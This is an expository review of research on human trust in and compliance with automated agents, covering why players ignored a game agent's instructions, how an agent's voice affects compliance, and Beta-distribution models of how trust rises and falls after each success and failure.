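Moran and colleagues identify six kinds of reason for not following an instruction. Only one of them requires any distrust of the agent.

| Reason | What happened in the game | Requires distrust? |
|---|---|---|
| Team priorities | A team that wanted to stay together ignored instructions that would have split it up | No |
| Distance | Players chose a nearby station over a distant one | No |
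| Timing | The call came while players were running or hiding | No |
| Leaders | One or two members chose the route for everyone | No |
| Mishearing | The player got the message wrong or missed it | No, though it can cause distrust |
| Mistrust | Players thought the message was false or a trap | Yes |

In one filmed discussion, the players chose where to go almost entirely by distance. The Instructor had told some of them to go to a venue called the Lanes and another to go to John Street. The player with the John Street instruction pointed out that the Lanes were close, and they all agreed to go there. He didn't follow his instruction, though he had expressed no doubt about John Street. In another scene, players were comparing three different destinations over their maps when they noticed a police officer right behind them. They ran, and nobody followed any of the three instructions.

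When teammates were told to go to different destinations, they could not all comply if they stayed together. For example, if a team of six has two players assigned to each of three stations and moves as a group, at most two players can comply on the next move, even if all six trust the agent completely.

Moran and colleagues warn designers not to treat an ignored instruction as a deliberate refusal, as the Instructor did. It could detect only that a player had swiped at the wrong station, and it responded with the same reproachful question about trust whether the player had misheard the name of a pub or thought the whole thing was a trap. Researchers make the same mistake when they infer distrust from low compliance.

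When distrust did play a part, some of it arose because players thought a recommendation meant a bonus. Several teams went to a recommended station expecting more than 100 points, got 100, and ignored later recommendations. One player said he didn't trust the agent because "everything was 100 points". The researchers counted the instruction as correct because the station was live, even though it gave no bonus.

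Some of the distrust seems to result from non-compliance more than cause it. Teams that had decided to stay together dismissed any message that conflicted with that plan as irrelevant or untrustworthy. In one team, a player proposed ignoring all the messages because they were probably meant to separate the players, and a teammate then said she thought the information was false. A team that already has a reason to ignore an instruction will find it convenient to disbelieve it, and it is hard to tell from film of the discussion whether the disbelief or the decision to ignore the instruction came first.

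### Obeying an agent they distrusted

Players also obeyed an agent they did not trust. They treated the Instructor as an authority. It announced the start and end of the game, and some players thought it would also decide who the Cargo was. Many assumed it could punish them. One said after the game that the call about ignoring its instructions had intimidated and worried her. Another compared the voice to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks.

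Fear of a penalty can make it sensible to obey an instruction that is probably wrong. The rule for unequal costs in the previous section says to follow an instruction if the chance $p$ that it is right exceeds $W/(W+R)$, where $W$ is the cost of following a wrong instruction and $R$ is the cost of rejecting a right one. Suppose that disobedience also carries a penalty $F$, whether or not the instruction was right. Following then costs $(1-p)W$ on average and rejecting costs $pR + F$, so the player should follow if

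$$p > \frac{W - F}{W + R}$$

If a player loses 100 points for either following a wrong instruction or ignoring a right one, and there is no added penalty for disobedience, she should follow any instruction that is more likely right than wrong. If she expects to lose another 40 points for disobeying, the threshold falls to 30%, so she should follow an instruction that she thinks has a 40% chance of being right. An observer would see her comply even though she would report on a questionnaire that the agent was probably misleading her.

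Players may follow an instruction to avoid a penalty that doesn't exist, as long as they believe it does. In Cargo, players worried about the consequences of disobedience mostly during the first few check-ins, before they had seen what happened to people who disobeyed. Compliance based on this worry should therefore weaken as users learn that they aren't penalized for disobeying, although Moran and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

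Other experiments had conflicting results on whether people comply more with a robot that has authority. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews several of them. In one, people complied more with a robot when they thought it had greater authority than the experimenter, but Saunderson and Nejat found that people complied more when the robot was not authoritative. In a third experiment, participants worked with a human and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced them more. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments administered by a robot, and may not accept that a robot has the authority to punish. The Cargo players had paid for a game in which a computer gave the orders, so they had largely accepted its authority before the first call.

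### Reliability as the players saw it

Moran and colleagues conclude that "reliability is subjective". They argue that trust depends on how reliable the user thinks the agent is, so an agent that needs people's trust must give correct instructions and make sure users can see that they are correct. Cargo supports the first claim, about perceived reliability, well. The agent was 100% reliable for everyone, so differences in actual reliability cannot explain why some players trusted it and others called it a liar.

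Players could check an instruction only by following it. Those who went to the recommended station learned within minutes that it had credits. A team that ignored the recommendation and happened to pick another station with credits still scored, but learned nothing about the station it had skipped. Distrust could therefore persist, because the players who most needed evidence that the Instructor was right were the least likely to collect it. One player came to believe the Instructor after a station it had recommended from the start produced credits, but others kept their low opinion even after it had sent them to stations with credits.

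The timing of players' statements about trust also mattered. Many players expressed disbelief during the game, but in interviews afterwards several said they had trusted the Instructor because every place it sent them had points. These may be different people, since only some of the players were interviewed. But the Instructor's record was also much easier to assess once the game was over, so a questionnaire at the end might have recorded much more trust than the teams had shown during play.

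Perceived reliability still can't fully explain players' decisions. A player could believe that every tip so far had been correct and still expect the next one to be a trap, because a good con would build trust first. Most of the reasons in the table would also have led players to ignore even instructions they thought were correct.

### Whether a human voice gets more compliance

Moran and colleagues also thought that the Instructor's manner affected the players. They report that using real names made people more willing to engage, and that the question about trust changed how they dealt with the agent afterwards. But every player got the same treatment, so the study had no comparison group. Studies that deliberately varied an agent's voice and manner have had conflicting results.

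In *Trust Me on This One*, Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021) gave 163 people an online general knowledge quiz of 20 questions. After each answer, an assistant commented and the participant answered again. The assistant either cast vague doubt on the participant's choice or steered them toward another answer, but it never confirmed an answer or hinted at the correct one. One group read the comments as text, another heard them in a synthetic voice, and a third heard a voice actor, who sometimes added an "oh" or an "uhm".

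Participants changed their answers 19% of the time with text, 23% with the robotic voice and 30% with the human voice. Only the difference between text and the human voice was statistically significant. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the assistant, since people sometimes change their minds when they see a question twice, and there was no group without advice to show how often this happens. But this applies equally to all three groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

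*Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents* (Scott-Sharoni, 2025), a doctoral project of four studies at Georgia Tech, found nearly the reverse. In the first study, people answered trivia questions, learned the AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. Those who rated the agent as more humanlike liked it more but changed their answers less. In the second study, people made moral judgements, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged them. They again conformed less to the humanlike agent than to the robotic one, whether the agent's moral advice was good or bad.

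The third study used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. People cooperated less with the humanlike agent than with the robotic one. They also retaliated against the humanlike agent even when this lowered their own scores, which they didn't do with the robotic agent. The fourth study used a simulated automated vehicle. Participants consistently preferred the humanlike agent, but which agent they complied with more varied with the driving style and the situation.

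Scott-Sharoni suggests that these results partly reflect automation bias, which Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) links to a tendency to see machines as more objective than humans. That tendency would favor the robotic voice. She also suggests that people unconsciously expect more of an agent that seems human, and so hold its failures against it. The article concludes that "robotic beats relatable" when safety and compliance are at stake. That conclusion is too strong, because no agent consistently did best in the vehicle study, which was the most like a safety task. The prisoner's dilemma is also weak evidence about compliance, because it measures cooperation and gives players no instruction to follow.

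The two quizzes conflict less than they appear to. Schreuter and colleagues found a higher rate for the human voice than for the robotic one, but the difference could easily have been chance. Scott-Sharoni's trivia result is about how humanlike people *thought* the agent was. Someone sceptical of AI answers might hear the voice as more human, or someone who has just rejected several answers might later remember the agent as more human. The moral judgement study is better evidence because it compared two different agents.

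In *Influence of Robots’ Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance*, Becker, Braach and colleagues (2025) tested whether a natural voice would make people rely too much on a bad adviser. First, 60 people helped choose one natural and one mechanical voice. In the main study, 68 people played Battleship, in which players guess where ships are hidden on a grid, with a robot that gave advice. Becker and colleagues measured trust by players' acceptance of the advice and compliance by their response time. These labels can be confusing because most researchers would call accepting advice compliance, and a fast response is at best a sign that the player didn't stop to think.

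People thought the robot with the natural voice was safer, and they were more likely to rely on it despite repeated wrong advice. But Becker and colleagues found no direct effect of the voice on trust, and they conclude that natural voices might not lead to overreliance. These findings are consistent if the natural voice mainly made people respond faster, affecting how long they thought about the advice more than whether they accepted it.

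### When the effect of a voice depends on the words

The effect of an agent's voice can also depend on what the agent says, even when the voice seems to matter overall. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (Romeo, Torre and colleagues, 2025), 60 people helped Pepper, a humanoid robot, find treasure in a maze while they watched through its camera from the next room. At each junction, Pepper recommended a direction aloud and the participant chose which way to go. Some recommendations led to dead ends, after which Pepper blamed its sensors, promised to do better or denied that it was at fault. Half the participants heard Pepper's childlike default voice, and the others heard a more modern synthetic voice that sounded like an adult woman.

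Participants in Romeo and colleagues' study accepted 85% of the robot's recommendations with either voice (448 of 526 with the modern voice and 450 of 528 with the default one). Romeo and colleagues report that people followed the robot more often with the modern voice, but that difference appears only when the results are divided by what the robot said after a mistake.

| After a mistake, the robot | Followed, modern voice | Followed, default voice |
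|---|---|---|
| Denied that it was at fault | 90% | 81% |
| Blamed its sensors | 87% | 88% |
| Promised to do better | 79% | 87% |

The modern voice's reported advantage seems to come from the robot that denied its mistakes. The default voice did better with the robot that made promises. Each combination had only ten participants, so a few stubborn people could have changed any of these percentages. Three participants said they had chosen based on their own attitudes, such as stubbornness. It is safest to conclude that neither voice was better in general.

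The questionnaires showed no overall effect of voice either. The default voice got the highest ratings when the robot blamed its sensors, but that combination did not produce unusually high compliance. Romeo and colleagues see this as another case in which people's stated opinions differ from their behaviour. In *The impact of voice on trust attributions*, Torre similarly criticises voice research in general for often relying on what people say about a speaker, which doesn't predict whether they will act on their trust.

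Intonation and wording may matter more than whether a voice sounds human. In *An Experiment in Prosody and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Alvarado, Ward and Lameris had people play a collaborative game with four versions of an AI player, with or without words and with or without appropriate prosody (the rhythm, stress and pitch of speech). Players judged that prosody contributed about 25% of the value of the agent's speech and was especially important for warnings, instructions and encouragement, although individual preferences varied a lot. These are opinions about usefulness, and players might follow a monotone instruction just as often. But *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* reviews an experiment by Goetz and colleagues in which people complied more when the robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task.

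*In the same boat* reports an experiment in which people complied more with a robot's suggestions when it mentioned and gestured toward things in their shared surroundings. The Cargo Instructor could not do anything like this. It had information about which stations a player had visited, but not about whether the player was currently running away from a policeman.

### Whether performance outweighs the voice

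With enough time, people may judge an agent mostly by what it does. Westby, Radke and colleagues (2023), in *Building Better Human-Agent Teams*, tested this with 69 people in 20 teams, who worked over a video call on a puzzle with seven milestones. The teams had to find the rule behind each of several curses on treasure chests, then decode a secret word. An agent called the AI Puzzle Master joined each call as a voice with a black screen and gave six clues over 40 minutes. Its voice was either human or robotic, and its clues were either helpful or misleading. For example, one curse applied only when none of the gems in a chest touched. The helpful agent said the rule was about separation between the gems, and the misleading one said it was about their sizes.

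Trust depended heavily on whether the clues were helpful. With the robotic voice, helpful clues raised trust by nearly 16 points on a scale from 6 to 30. The choice of voice made no significant difference. Part of this result was almost guaranteed, because the trust questionnaire asked people whether the Puzzle Master had given helpful clues. Still, participants generally noticed when the clues were bad, which they might not have done.

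The researchers didn't record how often teams acted on a clue, so the effect on compliance can only be inferred from their progress. After 30 minutes, teams with the helpful agent had reached 1.4 more milestones than teams with the misleading one. At 40 minutes the difference was no longer statistically significant, and Westby and colleagues suggest that teams had realised the advice was bad and begun to ignore it. Several teams sped up after realising the agent was unhelpful. But the gap had only narrowed from 1.4 milestones to 1.2, and the estimate had become less precise, so the results don't show that teams with the misleading agent caught up. The voice made no significant difference at either point, although with five teams per combination the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

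Speech may reduce the trust people lose when a robot makes mistakes. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), faults significantly reduced trust in the experiment without speech, but not in the one where the robot spoke. This is suggestive, but the difference in significance does not establish that the size of the effect differed between the two experiments.

*Trust in artificial voices* (Torre, Goslin and colleagues, 2018) uses investment games to test more directly whether a good first impression survives bad behaviour. In each of 20 rounds, a participant received £8 and decided how much to invest with a computer agent, which spoke a sentence about strategy before each decision. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the agent returned part of it. A generous agent always returned more than the participant had invested, and a mean one always returned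 less. The amount invested was the measure of trust.

In the first experiment, 44 people heard either a standard southern English accent or a Liverpool accent. In earlier research, British listeners had rated the southern accent as trustworthy and the Liverpool accent lower. A second experiment, with 108 people, replaced the Liverpool accent with a Birmingham accent, which also had low ratings.

| Average investment per round | Generous agent | Mean agent |
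|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, southern accent | £6.34 | £2.14 |
| Experiment 1, Liverpool accent | £5.30 | £3.06 |
| Experiment 2, southern accent | £5.81 | £3.05 |
| Experiment 2, Birmingham accent | £5.46 | £3.56 |

People invested more with a generous agent when it had the southern accent, and less with a mean one. Torre and colleagues call this a congruency effect. They suggest that people expect better behaviour from an agent with a trustworthy voice and punish it more when it disappoints them, while a mean agent with a less trusted voice behaves as they expected. If so, a satnav with a reassuring voice would annoy its driver more when it gave a wrong direction. The agent's behaviour affected investments much more than its accent did. In the first experiment, people invested about £3.20 more with generous agents than with mean ones, while the accent changed investments by about £1. In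 the second, the accent's effect was about half that or less.

The figures also fit a simpler description, which is that people adjusted more to the southern-accented agent's behaviour than to the Liverpool-accented agent's. In the first experiment, the gap between the generous and mean versions was £4.20 for the southern agent and £2.24 for the Liverpool one. Either disappointed expectations or closer attention to one of the voices would produce that pattern.

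In a third experiment, 120 people played the same kind of game with a small humanoid robot that had either a natural or a synthetic voice. When the robot was generous, people invested slightly more with the synthetic voice, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. When it was mean, investments fell during the first half of the game with both voices. Surprisingly, they rose again in the second half, when people invested more with the natural voice.

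Torre and colleagues also count this as congruency, which would mean that people had expected better behaviour from the synthetic voice. Earlier ratings of the accents supported such a claim in their first two experiments, but they offer no ratings of the robot's voices. In Scott-Sharoni's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, people punished the humanlike agent more for failing to cooperate. Disappointed expectations can explain either result, depending on which voice people expected more from. To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to ask participants what they expect of a voice before the agent acts.

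## How trust changes after each success and failure

In Torre and colleagues' investment games, people adjusted mainly to what the agent did in each round. The speed of that adjustment matters when an agent becomes less reliable, because users remain exposed to its new mistakes until they change how they respond to it. Researchers measure the adjustment by asking people to rate their trust repeatedly and comparing each rating with the one before.

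### Three patterns in trust ratings

Trust ratings taken after each trial tend to show three patterns. Trust after a trial stays close to trust before it (continuity). A failure lowers trust more than a success raises it (negativity bias). Trust settles as a person gains experience with the same agent (stabilization).

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an early demonstration by Lee and Moray (1992), in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant over three days and rated their trust after each trial. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply each time it failed. The pump failed in only two of 50 trials, though, so each failure may have had a large effect simply because it was rare.

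Yang and colleagues therefore tested an aid that failed more often. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, people answered, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

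| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust by roughly as much as three successes raised it, even for an aid that failed often. The effect of a single success or failure did not depend significantly on the aid's overall reliability. Final trust was still lower for the less reliable aids because they failed more often. It was 57 for the 70% reliable aid, 74 for the 80% reliable aid and 82 for the 90% reliable aid.

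The table also shows that changes in trust depended on more than whether the aid was right. When people had been right at first, a wrong recommendation lowered their trust by 5.0 points if they gave in to it and 3.7 if they kept their own answer. Yang and colleagues call this an outcome bias, since the recommendation was equally wrong in both cases. Compliance therefore affects trust, because a user who follows a bad instruction loses more trust in the agent than one who overrules it.

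A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person had been wrong (1.9 points) than when they had already been right (1.2). A failure lowered trust slightly more when the person had known the answer, but that difference could have been chance.

### Guo and Yang's model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model that reproduces all three patterns. It treats trust after trial $i$ as a number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first, $\alpha$, is a running total of good experience with the agent, and the second, $\beta$, is a running total of bad experience.

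Each person starts with some $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, which represent their attitude before the first trial. A success then adds a fixed amount $w_s$ to $\alpha$, and a failure adds a fixed amount $w_f$ to $\beta$:

$$\text{success: } \alpha_i = \alpha_{i-1} + w_s \qquad \text{failure: } \beta_i = \beta_{i-1} + w_f$$

The other total stays as it was. Expected trust is the share of good experience in the whole:

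$$\text{expected trust} = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i}$$

Writing $D$ for $\alpha + \beta$ before the trial, a little algebra gives the size of each change:

$$\text{rise after a success} = \frac{w_s\,\beta}{D(D + w_s)} \qquad \text{fall after a failure} = \frac{w_f\,\alpha}{D(D + w_f)}$$

Continuity follows because each trial only adds to existing totals. Stabilization follows because $D$ grows with every trial, so an outcome moves trust less than it would have earlier. If $w_f$ is larger than $w_s$, failures usually move trust more than successes do.

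Failures can have the larger effect even if the two weights are equal. The fall after a failure is then $\alpha/\beta$ times the rise after a success, so someone whose trust stands at 0.8 loses four times as much from a failure as she gains from a success, because she learns little from a success she expected. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, trust at the end averaged about 71 out of 100. By this reasoning, failures would have about 2.4 times the effect of successes even without any bias, and the observed ratio was around three. Some of what researchers call negativity bias may therefore be ordinary surprise, although a trust rating is not exactly an estimate of probability. Guo and Yang's model accounts for surprise, and when they fitted it to data, failures still generally carried more weight.

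The data came from an earlier experiment, in which 39 people steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. An automatic detector, which was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, alerted them when it found a threat. They rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang used the data from the other 38 people, along with that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

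Guo and Yang's model had a typical error (root mean square error) of 0.072, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Lee and Moray's older model had an error of 0.101, and OPTIMo had 0.139. The comparison is a little unfair to OPTIMo, which normally also uses data on people's behavior, such as when they take over from the robot. Guo and Yang removed that information so that all three models used the same record of successes and failures.

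Some participants did not behave as the model predicts. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. Most were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust moved with the drones' performance and then settled. The trust of "oscillators" kept swinging. "Disbelievers" reported low trust throughout, so a decline in reliability changes little for them.

### Why a long good record delays adjustment

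Suppose a user starts with $\alpha = \beta = 2$, so that her expected trust is 0.5, and that $w_s = 1$ and $w_f = 3$. She then sees 100 trials from an agent with 90% reliability. The 90 successes add 90 to $\alpha$ and the 10 failures add 30 to $\beta$:

$$\frac{2 + 90}{(2 + 90) + (2 + 30)} = \frac{92}{124} \approx 0.74$$

Now the agent's reliability drops to 50%. Over the next 20 trials, 10 successes add 10 to $\alpha$ and 10 failures add 30 to $\beta$:

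$$\frac{102}{102 + 62} = \frac{102}{164} \approx 0.62$$

Half of the agent's last 20 instructions were wrong, but her trust has fallen by only 0.12. If the agent stayed at 50% indefinitely, her trust would eventually fall much further. For an agent with constant reliability $r$, the starting values stop mattering and trust approaches

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1 - r)\,w_f}$$

which is 0.75 at 90% reliability and 0.25 at 50%. She needs about 62 trials at the new reliability to get halfway from 0.74 to 0.25, and nearly 550 to get down to 0.30.

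The delay depends on how much good experience came before the decline.

| Trials at 90% reliability | Trust at that point | Trust after 20 more trials at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

These three users trusted the agent about equally before it deteriorated, and they then saw equally bad performance. The newcomer lost almost half her trust, while the veteran lost very little. A questionnaire just before the decline would not have predicted this difference, because it would have measured their trust without measuring the experience it was based on.

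The delay occurs because the model assumes that the agent's ability is constant, which Guo and Yang list among its limitations. If ability never changes, old outcomes are as informative as recent ones, so it makes sense to weight them equally. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ therefore contain all the information about the past that the model uses. The order of events has no effect. In the example, trust would also end at 0.62 if the 20 trials at 50% came before the 100 at 90%, even though the agent would then have improved instead of becoming worse.

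### Giving recent events more weight

The simplest remedy is to give old experience less weight. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) adds a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, that shrinks the earlier $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at every step. After a success, for example, $\alpha_i = \gamma\alpha_{i-1} + w_s$ and $\beta_i = \gamma\beta_{i-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an outcome from 20 trials ago counts 36% as much as the latest one. If successes and failures are spread evenly, the same user would respond as follows.

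| | No discounting | $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after 100 trials at 90% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Trust after 20 more at 50% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Fall after a single failure at trial 101 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The user who forgets adapts much faster, and at practically the same speed whether the good run lasted 100 trials or 1,000. But her trust never fully settles. A single failure by an agent that is still 90% reliable lowers her trust by 0.09, however long she has used it, so she may stop trusting a good agent after a few chance failures.

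An older model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, also gives recent events more weight. Trust $T$ after trial $n$ is a mixture of previous trust and the user's current belief $B$ about what the automation can do, plus random noise:

$$T(n) = (1 - s)\,T(n-1) + s\,B(n) + \epsilon(n)$$

The number $s$ sets how quickly trust catches up with belief. When $s$ is small, trust lags behind even if the user already believes the agent has become less reliable. Lee and Moray's 1992 model also starts from trust on the previous trial, but adds terms for the system's output and for faults on the current and previous trials.

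Guo and Yang's lower error does not show which kind of model would best describe trust as reliability declines. Their drones had constant reliability, so a model that never discounts older experience was at no disadvantage.

*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) tested agents whose capability varied. Each of 80 people searched a hidden grid for odd circles alongside an automatic searcher, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of those it found, depending on the searcher's colour. In one group, the searcher's capability changed from trial to trial, and in the other it stayed the same for 21 trials at a time. For the first group, a model given only the current searcher's capability predicted trust with an error of 0.097. Adding information from earlier trials reduced the error to 0.067. For the second group, it fell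 from 0.062 to 0.048.

People's ratings therefore depended on more than the searcher they were rating, and Dekarske and colleagues suggest that recent trials may have weighed more heavily. But everyone in a group saw the trials in the same order, so the model could have learned that order as well as people's habits. When they tested each group's model on the other group, one did slightly worse than the simple version and the other did only marginally better.

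### A few confident mistakes

These models predict that trust recovers from a brief run of failures once the agent performs well again, whether or not they give older experience less weight. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game. For each of 60 questions, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the truth. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

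The AI was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. One group saw only this normal behaviour. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers given with high confidence, then 45 more normal ones. Bets averaged 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the second. The second group also became worse at judging the AI, getting 78% of their judgements right compared with 89% in the first.

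Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet soon after (to question 40) | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 2.9¢ |

The people who saw five mistakes were no closer to the control group late in the game than soon after the mistakes. With the weights from the worked example, Guo and Yang's model predicts that the gap in trust would shrink by about two-thirds between question 15 and question 60. A model with forgetting also predicts a shrinking gap. Neither model explains why nine mistakes lowered bets no further than five did. People seem instead to have formed a judgment of the AI after a handful of mistakes and kept it.

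The bets are an imperfect measure of trust because participants could also bet that the AI was wrong. A low bet shows that a participant was unsure whether the AI was right. Such uncertainty makes sense after this failure, since the five wrong answers lowered the AI's reliability and also made its confidence, the only clue participants had, look useless. Bets also fell, but by less, when the AI instead gave five correct answers with low confidence.

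When the AI made its confident mistakes only on maths questions, or only on trivia, people afterwards bet less on both kinds. Their bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and 0.53 cents on the other. In Lee and See's terms, people's trust had some functional specificity but not much. An agent that gets worse at one kind of task can therefore lose trust on tasks it still does well.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also trained several models to predict each bet. A model given only the AI's current confidence was off by 2.9 cents on average. Adding averages of the person's past bets and judgements reduced the error to 2.0 cents. A recurrent neural network, which processes the interactions in order and can learn which ones to retain, did best, with an error of 1.8 cents. Most of the improvement therefore came from including the person's history, and only a little from its exact order.

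### Losing trust in a robot and starting again

In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021), 32 people took apart electric car batteries with a virtual robot seen through a headset. Each person did this once with a reliable robot and once with an unreliable one, in either order. Each run had five batteries, the first with no rusty screws and each later one with more than the one before. The reliable robot removed every screw, while the unreliable one failed on the rusty screws, first by getting stuck and finally by hitting the fifth battery and causing an explosion.

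Trust on a seven-point scale rose from 5.22 to 6.00 with the reliable robot and fell from 5.88 to 2.69 with the unreliable one. More than half of that fall came with the explosion, but Alhaji and colleagues estimate that even without it, trust fell about twice as fast as it rose. The scale accounts for some of this difference, because people who begin above 5 have much more room to go down than up.

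The change in trust between the two runs is harder to explain with the models. The half who started with the unreliable robot ended that run with trust of 2.31. After one battery without rusty screws in the next run, their trust was 4.81. By the end it was 5.88, close to the 6.12 of those who had met the reliable robot first. With 16 people per group, Alhaji and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate lasting effect, but a jump of 2.5 points after one easy battery is far more than a gradual model would produce.

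Perhaps participants treated the new run as a new or repaired robot, which the betting game gave them no reason to do. If so, a visible fresh start affects trust more than the number of successes since the last failure. That could harm users when an update makes an agent worse, because a new version number may lead them to forgive old failures that are still relevant.

### What a count of successes leaves out

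People can trust two agents differently even when the agents fail equally often. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 people defended cities from falling missiles with agents that helped them aim. When the agents played alone, two hit about 70% of the missiles and two hit about 30%. In each pair, one agent's aim was consistently off in one direction, such as above and to the right, and the other's errors were random. People could take over the aiming at any time, and only they could fire.

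| | Trust (1 to 11) | Seconds the person spent aiming, per 90-second round | Missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability, predictable errors | 7.82 | 5.3 | 82% |
| High reliability, random errors | 6.28 | 10.6 | 72% |
| Low reliability, predictable errors | 2.16 | 24.2 | 60% |
| Low reliability, random errors | 2.17 | 27.7 | 58% |

Predictability raised trust in the good agents but did not affect trust in the bad ones, perhaps because that trust was already near the bottom of the scale. A model that counts only the agent's successes and failures would predict equal trust in both good agents.

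A user can correct for an error that always goes the same way, much as a driver learns that her satnav announces every turn slightly late. This makes the result harder to interpret. The two agents were equally reliable on their own, but people destroyed more missiles with the predictable one, and that success may be why they trusted it more.

The kind of mistake also affects trust. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) tested an image-recognition system with 50 licensed pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the prescribed pill with one of the filled vial, then accepted or rejected the vial. In one block of 100 vials, they saw the AI's assessment before they decided. In another, they saw it only after deciding, and only if it differed from their decision. The AI was normally 98.5% accurate, but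 Kim and colleagues included more of the images that it got wrong, which lowered its accuracy in the study to about 79%.

The pharmacists showed all three patterns. Their trust at one moment correlated strongly with their trust just before. It changed by an average of 2.98 points out of 100 after a correct assessment and by 15.80 after a wrong one. The changes also became smaller with experience, by about 0.4 points with each further error, so the twentieth error lowered trust by roughly eight points less than the first.

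The gap between the 2.98-point rise after a correct assessment and the 15.80-point fall after an error is probably exaggerated. In a block with 79 correct assessments and 21 errors, changes of that size would lower trust by about 96 points, nearly the whole scale. Kim and colleagues excluded the most extreme changes before their analysis, and some of those were probably large recoveries.

Trust fell most, by 18.1 points, when the AI wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had correctly accepted a vial. It fell by 16.0 points when the AI wrongly flagged a correct vial before the pharmacist had decided. It fell by only 10.8 points when the pharmacist wrongly rejected a correct vial and the AI silently agreed, though this happened rarely. Like the people in the picture task, the pharmacists seem to have judged the AI's mistakes partly by whether they had made the same mistake themselves.

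Trust in the AI fell less when it approved the wrong drug than when it rejected the right one. Approving the wrong drug lowered trust by 12.8 points when the AI's assessment came first and by 9.6 points when the AI responded only to disagree. Yet a wrong drug can harm a patient, while a false rejection only means checking the vial again. An AI that began approving more wrong drugs could therefore keep more trust than one that began rejecting more right ones, and pharmacists might check its work less carefully if trust guided their checking. Kim and colleagues did not analyse whether changes in trust affected the pharmacists' later decisions.

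### Ratings that do not move

A smooth curve of average trust can also hide how each person's trust changes. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI help for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the trials, the estimate did not change.

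Biswas and colleagues compared the changes with those of an ideal learner:

$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

Here $p_0$ is the person's estimate at the start, $S$ is how many trials' worth of evidence that estimate counts for, and $c$ and $f$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers since. This is Guo and Yang's formula for expected trust with both weights set to 1. On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as the ideal learner's, because people usually left the slider where it was. When they did move it, they moved it 95% as far as the ideal learner on average. The more an outcome contradicted their estimate, the more likely they were to move it.

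A person may learn something from an outcome and still leave their rating unchanged. For someone who starts at 70% with $S = 10$, the ideal learner's estimate rises by less than three points after one success, and many people wouldn't bother to move a slider for so small a change. But if some users really ignore small surprises, a gradual decline in reliability could continue for some time without affecting their trust, even though average trust across all users falls steadily.

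### From trust to the next decision

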